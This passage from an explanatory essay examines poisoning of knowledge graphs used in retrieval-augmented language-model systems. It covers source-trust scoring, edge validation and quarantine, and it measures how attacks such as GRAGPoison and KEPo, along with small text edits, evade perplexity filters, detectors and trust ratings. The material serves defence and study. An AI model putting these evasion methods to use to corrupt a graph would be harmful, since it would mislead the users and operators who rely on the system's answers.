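The method first estimates which claims each page contains. For each extractor, R is the chance that it reports a claim that is on the page, and Q is the chance that it reports one that isn't. The method adds log(R/Q) to a claim's total for each extractor that reports it, and log((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative, for each extractor that doesn't. The best extractor has an R of 0.99 and a Q of 0.01, so its report adds 4.6, while a report from a poor one adds only 0.4. On one of the Kenyan pages, only the poor extractor reports "USA". The total for that claim is −9.4, so the method treats the report as a misreading.

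The second step weighs the pages. Each page that makes a claim adds

log(nA / (1 − A))

to the claim's total, where A is the page's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. With A at 0.6 and n at 10, each page adds 2.7. "USA" gets 10.8 from four pages and "Kenya" gets 5.4 from two, which translate into probabilities of 0.995 and 0.004.

The method then sets each page's estimated accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states, re-estimates the quality of the extractors, and repeats the process. A claim becomes more probable when accurate pages state it, which in turn raises the estimated accuracy of the pages that state it. Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples and scored about 119 million pages.

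They checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off-topic or incorrectly extracted. None failed because of false facts. Fifteen popular gossip sites all scored in the bottom half.

The improvement in ranking over a simpler model depended on good starting values. When Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, an existing database of facts, separating the two kinds of error raised the score for ranking true triples above false ones from 0.630 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. With default starting values, the score was slightly lower than the simpler model's (0.439 against 0.454), although the estimated probabilities were more accurate.

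This method is also harder to use on a company's graph. Most pipelines use a single extractor, so there are no others to check it against. Repeating the extraction helps only with errors that vary between runs. The formula also assumes one true answer per question, which suits nationality better than a carmaker's suppliers. Dong and colleagues found that this assumption worked well in practice, but in Denby's archive Harlow and Orrin could both be genuine suppliers.

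The method assumes that sources are independent, and Dong and colleagues leave detecting copying across the web as an open problem. An attacker could also earn a high accuracy score by publishing mostly true claims. A page with 19 well-known facts and one false claim would score about 0.95, and that score would make the false claim seem more credible.

### Trust filters and misleading sources

Thornton also tested a simpler trust filter, which scores each item from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its source and removes those below 0.6. Thornton gave the planted documents scores of 0.3 to 0.4, so the filter was certain to remove them. The filter ran only on top of the permission check, which already removed the leaks between tenants, so the experiment couldn't show any extra protection. Thornton acknowledges that it didn't include planted documents with high scores.

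A real system has to work out the scores without knowing who the attacker is, which is particularly hard for new sources. Dong and colleagues give every source a default accuracy of 0.8, so a new attacker would pass Thornton's filter. A starting score of 0.5 would stop the attacker but also block a newly hired buyer who uploads the first contract with a new supplier. No other document mentions the contract yet, so nothing can raise the buyer's score. The operator could instead keep the edge from the contract and tell the user that its only source is new.

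Trusted sources can also mislead if someone edits them. In their fact-checking tests, Wang and colleagues gave each system three documents about a claim and replaced some or all of them with poisoned ones. One attack changed names, numbers or dates in genuine articles but kept their style and apparent source. When it replaced one document in three, average accuracy across the eight combinations of model and method fell from 51% to 28%. The other three attacks reduced it to between 32% and 41%. The systems chose among six labels, from "true" to "false" and "uncertain", so some wrong answers were close to the correct label. The tests didn't involve a knowledge graph, but they suggest that a familiar source makes a false claim more persuasive.

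A detailed record helps if it identifies who wrote the sentence an edge came from. If it names only the page's original author, an edited claim will be judged by that author's reputation. If it includes the page's version number and the editor's account, the operator can restore the earlier text and review the editor's other changes. But if the editor used a stolen password, the record will identify the account's owner instead of the attacker.

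Attackers may also forge the record itself. Thornton suggests having the system assign the labels, signing them cryptographically when a document arrives, and regularly comparing them with the company's identity records. A signature can reveal that someone changed a label later, but not that the label was wrong when it was signed. If a Denby employee uploads a forged contract, the signed record will correctly name the employee, the file and the time, but it won't reveal the forgery.

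Grouping documents by uploader fails when one person controls several accounts. If three accounts each uploaded a differently worded brochure, they would look like three independent sources, and the probability in the earlier example would return to 0.999. Controlling several accounts is harder inside a company that ties each account to an employee than on the open web, where anyone can register three domains. Shared mistakes can reveal copying, because independent sources are more likely to agree on a correct date than on the same wrong one. But if the brochures are accurate about everything except Orrin, the only mistake they share is the planted claim, and the operator would need to know it was false before using it as evidence of copying.

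## Can false edges be caught before they do harm?

Source records help an operator investigate an edge that someone already suspects, while edge validation looks for suspect edges before the system uses them. A validator can check whether an edge fits the schema (the rules about which kinds of things can have which relations), whether the cited text supports it, and whether it is true. An edge can pass one of these checks and fail another.

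| Edge | Origin | Fits the schema? | Text supports it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake housings, supplies, Denby Motors | A misreading of the purchasing memo | No | No | No |
| Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors | The memo's "would move half of its orders" | Yes | No | No |
| Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors | A planted brochure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harlow Castings, located in, Walsall | The extractor's own knowledge, not the memo | Yes | No | Yes |

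The edge from the planted brochure passes the first two tests because the attacker wrote the text that the validator compares it with. The validator needs evidence from another source to reject the edge.

### Rules about types and numbers

The simplest checks are fixed rules that an ordinary program applies to every edge. For RDF graphs, operators can write them in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium published as a standard in 2017. A type rule might require both ends of "supplies" to be organisations. This rule would reject an edge that names brake housings as a supplier, but it would accept "Orrin supplies Denby" even if that were false, because both are organisations.

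A cardinality rule limits how many edges of one type a node can have. If each company may have only one registered office, a second office triggers a warning, although the warning doesn't show which office is wrong. If an editor replaces the true office with a false one, the count stays at one and no warning appears.

Rules that require a minimum number of edges can reveal missing ones. A rule that every purchased part needs at least one supplier would catch the deletion of the only sentence naming Harlow, but not a change from "Harlow" to "Orrin".

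Type rules won't stop GRAGPoison or LogicPoison, because both replace an entity with another of the same type. The rules are also hard to apply in Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, which describe relations in free text. An operator would first have to sort those descriptions into types, and could introduce new mistakes.

### Does the text support the edge?

In an entailment check, a second model reads the edge and its source text and judges whether the edge follows from the text. This should catch a dropped "not" or the memo's planned supplier recorded as a current one. It misses the edge from the planted brochure, because the brochure states that Orrin supplies Denby.

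*GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a method for extracting graphs from text, uses a language model to judge together whether the text supports a triple and whether the triple is valid, because a triple can be malformed even when the fact appears in the text. It gives "beta-receptor, part of, plasma membrane" as an example of a valid triple. If an extractor reversed the two names, the source text would still mention both, but the triple would make the membrane part of the receptor.

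The second model needs enough context to do this well. If it receives only a chunk that opens with "the company", it can't tell that the company is Denby, and may reject a correct edge. A very strict check would also remove reasonable inferences, such as the inference that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public.

Small models can do this kind of checking very quickly. *GraphCheck* (2025) compared how long several methods took to check claims against long documents. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, took 0.01 seconds per claim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8.2 seconds and OpenAI's o1 took 17.4. If each edge took as long to check as one of these claims, checking 10,000 edges one after another would take under two minutes with MiniCheck, about 23 hours with Claude and two days with o1. The large models were current in early 2025, so today's times and prices will differ.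 But the gap is wide enough that an operator could reasonably run a small checker on every edge and use a larger model only for the doubtful ones.

### Is the edge true?

An operator can check the brochure's claim against a graph it already trusts. Denby could compare new supply edges with its register of approved suppliers, which would flag Orrin if the register doesn't list it. The check would miss a false claim about who owns Orrin, because the register doesn't cover ownership. It would also wrongly flag a supplier that Denby approved yesterday but hasn't yet added to the register. Most reference graphs are incomplete, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a fact is false.

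The system can also require corroboration, accepting an edge only when a second, independent source supports it. This stops a false edge that appears in a single brochure, but not one repeated in several brochures from one person's accounts. It also keeps out true edges, such as those for a new supplier that appears only in its contract.

A validator can also use a language model to check whether an edge looks plausible. *Less is More* calls this triple reflection. A model scores each triple without its source text, and the system deletes those with low scores. The model would probably reject brake housings as a supplier, but it has no way to determine which foundry supplies a private company.

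Together with merging duplicate entities, this removed about 40% of the entities and relations, and answers improved in four graph-based systems across four sets of questions. The graphs evidently contained plenty of material that didn't help. But the 40% includes merged duplicates, so it isn't a count of errors. The documents were also unpoisoned, so the better answers don't show that the method catches planted edges.

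### An agent that investigates each triple

Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough approach in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*. Their system, SHARP, uses a language model to investigate one triple at a time. It first retrieves similar cases from a store of 200 past investigations corrected by hand, then drafts a plan.

SHARP has five tools, which look up what an entity or relation means (including which types a relation allows), list an entity's neighbours, find paths of up to three edges between two entities, search Wikipedia, and search the web. The model uses each result to choose the next lookup, and gives a verdict when it has enough evidence or reaches a step limit.

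The researchers tested SHARP on samples of 1,000 triples from two public collections, FB15K-237 and Wikidata5M. They made half of the triples in each sample false by replacing one entity with another of the same type, much as an attacker might replace Harlow with Orrin. SHARP judged 87.1% of the FB15K-237 triples and 93.6% of the Wikidata5M triples correctly. The best competing methods reached 83.0% and 80.8%, respectively.

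On Wikidata5M, SHARP rejected true triples more often than it accepted false ones. It accepted 89.1% of the true triples. Its overall accuracy implies that it rejected about 98% of the false ones, and that about 98% of the triples it accepted were true. Checking cost between $0.006 and $0.011 per triple, depending on the collection, or roughly $60 to $110 for 10,000 edges.

These results are excellent for public facts, but a web page is unlikely to show who supplies Denby's brake housings. An operator could search the company's own contracts and invoices instead, but the planted document might be among them. The test also didn't include an attacker who tried to corrupt the evidence. If someone had edited a Wikipedia article to create the false edge, SHARP could retrieve that article as confirmation.

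The path search has a similar weakness. SHARP would find the two-edge paths that GRAGPoison's supporting entities create between Orrin and Denby, and might treat them as evidence that the firms do business.

### How many warnings would be right?

SHARP's test samples were half false, but planted edges are probably much rarer in a working graph. Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, of which 100 are poisoned, and a validator catches 80% of the poisoned edges but wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 good ones. It raises 80 + 495 = 575 flags, of which only 80 are right, and misses 20 poisoned edges. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewing all 575 takes about 48 hours.

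The table shows how the result changes with the validator and the number of poisoned edges. The second row uses the rates implied by SHARP's results on Wikidata5M. In the third row, a second validator with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged, and the operator acts only if both agree.

| Validator | Poisoned edges in 10,000 | Poisoned edges caught | Good edges flagged | Flags that are right (%) |
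|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 13.9 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 10.9% | 100 | 98 | 1,079 | 8.3 |
| Two independent checks, each 80% and 5% | 100 | 64 | 25 | 72 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6 |

With SHARP's rates, the operator misses only two poisoned edges but has twice as many flags to review. The pair of checks saves most of that work but misses 36 poisoned edges instead of 20. It works this well only if the two validators make independent mistakes. Two models that read the same planted brochure would probably both approve the edge, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the supplier register.

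Some attacks change a much smaller share of the graph. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack that changed 49 of the 311,419 structures in a HippoRAG 2 index and succeeded 94.4% of the time. If an operator checked every structure with the validator from the first row, about 15,600 would be flagged, 39 of them correctly. On the same set of questions, the same attack changed about 450 of the 9,328 structures in a Microsoft GraphRAG index. Nearly half of the flags in that index would be correct, because the changes make up a much larger share of it.

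The calculation also assumes that every edge the attacker didn't plant is correct, which is very unlikely given the measured error rates of extractors. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 other edges are ordinary mistakes, and the validator catches 80% of those too. It now raises 2,075 flags, of which 1,680 mark false edges, but only 80 of those edges were planted. Fixing the other 1,600 would improve the graph, but the operator could easily mistake the attack for ordinary extraction errors.

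### Quarantine and human review

An operator can quarantine a flagged edge instead of accepting or deleting it immediately. The system then stores the edge but doesn't use it in answers until it passes another check. One sensible rule is to quarantine any new edge that contradicts or replaces an existing one. If the brochure presents Orrin as Harlow's replacement, the system quarantines the claim, and a buyer at Denby can reject it.

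This rule misses a planted claim that contradicts nothing in the graph, such as a false owner for a firm that is new to it. Scorpius often planted claims of this kind. The rule also misses deletions unless the system treats a missing edge as a change that needs review. It also delays true updates: if Harlow's foundry burns down and Denby switches to Orrin, the graph will give the old answer until someone approves the new edge.

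A human reviewer can catch a false edge that passes every automatic test, for example by phoning Denby's purchasing department. But a reviewer who only compares the edge with the brochure will approve it, just as the entailment check did.

People also can't review every edge in a large graph. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a collection of 38 million triples drawn from a language model's own knowledge. People checked 200 of them, and an automated system with web search checked 1,000. The researchers put precision above 90%, so up to 3.8 million triples could be wrong.

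Random samples like these are good for estimating overall quality but poor for finding an attack. If someone had planted 100 triples among the 38 million, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one. Reviewers would do better to start with edges that contradict older ones or that affect important decisions.

### Defences tested against the attacks

The papers on GRAGPoison, KEPo and the small-edit attacks also test defences against these attacks, but none of the defences examines the extracted edges. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

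| Attack | Defence | What it inspects or changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAGPoison | Reword the question | Question | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| GRAGPoison | Let the model use its own knowledge | Instructions for answering | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| GRAGPoison | Compare the reasoning in three answers | Answers | Stopped about 10% of attacks on two subjects |
| GRAGPoison | Perplexity filter | Source text | AUC of 0.53 or 0.68 |
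| GRAGPoison | Add trust ratings | Source text | Success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% |
| KEPo | Reword the question | Question | Success fell from 41.6% to 41.3% |
| KEPo | Tell the model to ignore planted commands | Instructions for answering | Success fell from 41.6% to 41.5% |
| KEPo | Filter out suspicious commands | Retrieved text | Success fell from 41.6% to 41.0% |
| Targeted edits | Perplexity filter | Source text | F1 of 0.07 |
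| Targeted edits | Language-model detector | Source text | F1 of 0.13 |
| Universal edits | Perplexity filter | Source text | F1 of 0.04 |
| Universal edits | Language-model detector | Source text | F1 of 0.11 |
| Universal edits | Similarity to the original | Source text | F1 of 0.07 |

The KEPo figures are for questions about novels, and the results on cancer guidelines were similar. Two of the three defences Chen and colleagues chose are poorly suited to this attack, because they guard against hidden commands to the model and KEPo's text contains only a false history. The starting rates also match those for global search, where the attack was already weaker.

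Rewording the question does little against either attack, because a reworded question about Denby's brake housings still leads to Denby and its suppliers. Liang and colleagues used five rewordings per question, and the success rate didn't change in two of the four subjects.

They also removed an instruction that discouraged the model from using facts without supporting evidence, so it could draw on what it had learned in training. This helped most in medicine, where the attack's success rate fell by 5.8 points. It would presumably help less with facts about a private company's suppliers, which the training data would not cover.

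To compare reasoning, the system answered each question three times with a little randomness, and another model compared the steps behind each answer. Planted text should make the answers less consistent if it conflicts with the genuine text. But GRAGPoison's planted text says that the fact changed on a given date, which explains the conflict, so the model can reach the same wrong answer through the same steps each time. The comparison stopped almost no attacks on cyber-security questions.

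### What the text detectors measured

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but text written by a good language model usually reads naturally. When GPT-4o wrote GRAGPoison's text, the filter did barely better than guessing. When the weaker Llama model wrote it, the filter had to flag 60% of the clean text to catch 80% of the planted text. At that rate, in a collection with 100 planted passages and 9,900 clean ones, it would catch 80 planted passages and wrongly flag 5,940 clean ones.

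It is somewhat unclear what this test measured. Liang and colleagues report calculating perplexity with cl100k_base, a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities, so it can't produce a perplexity score by itself. Perplexity filters were also ineffective in other tests, though. In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, between 99.5% and 99.9% of the attack evaded one.

Wen and colleagues used GPT-2 for their perplexity filter. Their detector was a stronger language model prompted with a few examples of clean and poisoned text. On targeted edits, the detector had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.12, so about 86% of its warnings were wrong and it missed 88% of the altered chunks.

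This may be no better than choosing chunks at random. *The Little Prince* would fill about 20 chunks at Microsoft's newer default size. Three rewritten chunks would be 15% of them, so flagging chunks at random would give a precision of about 0.15. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues don't report how many chunks they used.

Their similarity check compares each chunk with its original version. On the universal attack, it had an F1 of only 0.07, probably because changing "the company" to "the group" hardly alters a paragraph's meaning. An operator who has the original could instead compare the two versions word by word and find every changed word.

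The operator could then rerun extraction on the changed chunk and list the edges that appeared or disappeared. That would direct a reviewer to the lost link between Denby and Orrin, which neither the perplexity filter nor the language-model detector checks for. The list would also include edges changed by legitimate edits or by random variation in extraction, but would be far shorter than a list of every edge in the graph. This works only for edits made after the operator saved a clean copy.

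Trust ratings had by far the largest effect. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to each paragraph rating the paragraph's trustworthiness, with three out of five for planted text and five out of five for clean text. GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell by almost half. But the researchers already knew which text was planted, as in Thornton's test of a trust filter. An attacker could also write a five-out-of-five rating into the planted text, since the ratings were sentences in the documents. Ratings in a separate field that uploaders can't edit would be safer, but the system would have to carry them through extraction and retrieval.

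### Checks at answer time

When a question arrives, HoG-GRAG (ACL 2026) splits it into steps and checks each one for inconsistencies. If the question is which town Denby's brake housings come from, checking the first step could reveal that the graph lists both Harlow and Orrin as the supplier. A check on the final answer might miss the problem, because Orrin really is in Sheffield.

Checking for inconsistency can't catch a false edge that conflicts with nothing else in the graph. If an editor has replaced Harlow's name with Orrin's in the only sentence about the supplier, the graph will list only Orrin. An attacker who expected the check could make this kind of swap, or use a dated notice like GRAGPoison's to make the two suppliers look consistent. But a second supplier can be genuine, since Denby may buy from both foundries, so the system shouldn't treat every one as a sign of poisoning.

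Validating edges when the system builds the graph means paying to check every edge once, including edges that no question ever uses. Checking at answer time covers only the edges relevant to a question, but each additional language-model call makes the user wait longer, and the system has to repeat the work for the next question unless it saves the result.

Fei and colleagues instead train the answering model to cope with a damaged graph. In DMI-RAG, one model makes harmless changes to the graph, and another makes damaging changes that are plausible and hard to recognise. The answering model learns to distinguish the two kinds of change and to prefer the answers that a clean graph supports. As it improves, the model that damages the graph has to make more convincing changes.

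When 30% of the edges were inserted, deleted or relabelled, DMI-RAG's share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. The best competing method fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 29.9%. With 10% of the edges altered, the relative drops were 4.2% for DMI-RAG and 12.3% for the best competing method. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 620 to 830 GPU-hours. Answers took 38% longer, which Fei and colleagues call negligible, but users might disagree.

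They also tested three attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked, which the GRAGPoison, KEPo and small-edit papers did not do for their defences. They report that the damage remained detectable in all three cases, because changes that fooled one part of the training were detectable by the other. But they don't report how many questions the system still answered correctly under these attacks. The attackers also wrote directly to the graph, so the tests don't show whether the training would help against an ordinary-looking false edge that an extractor took from a brochure.
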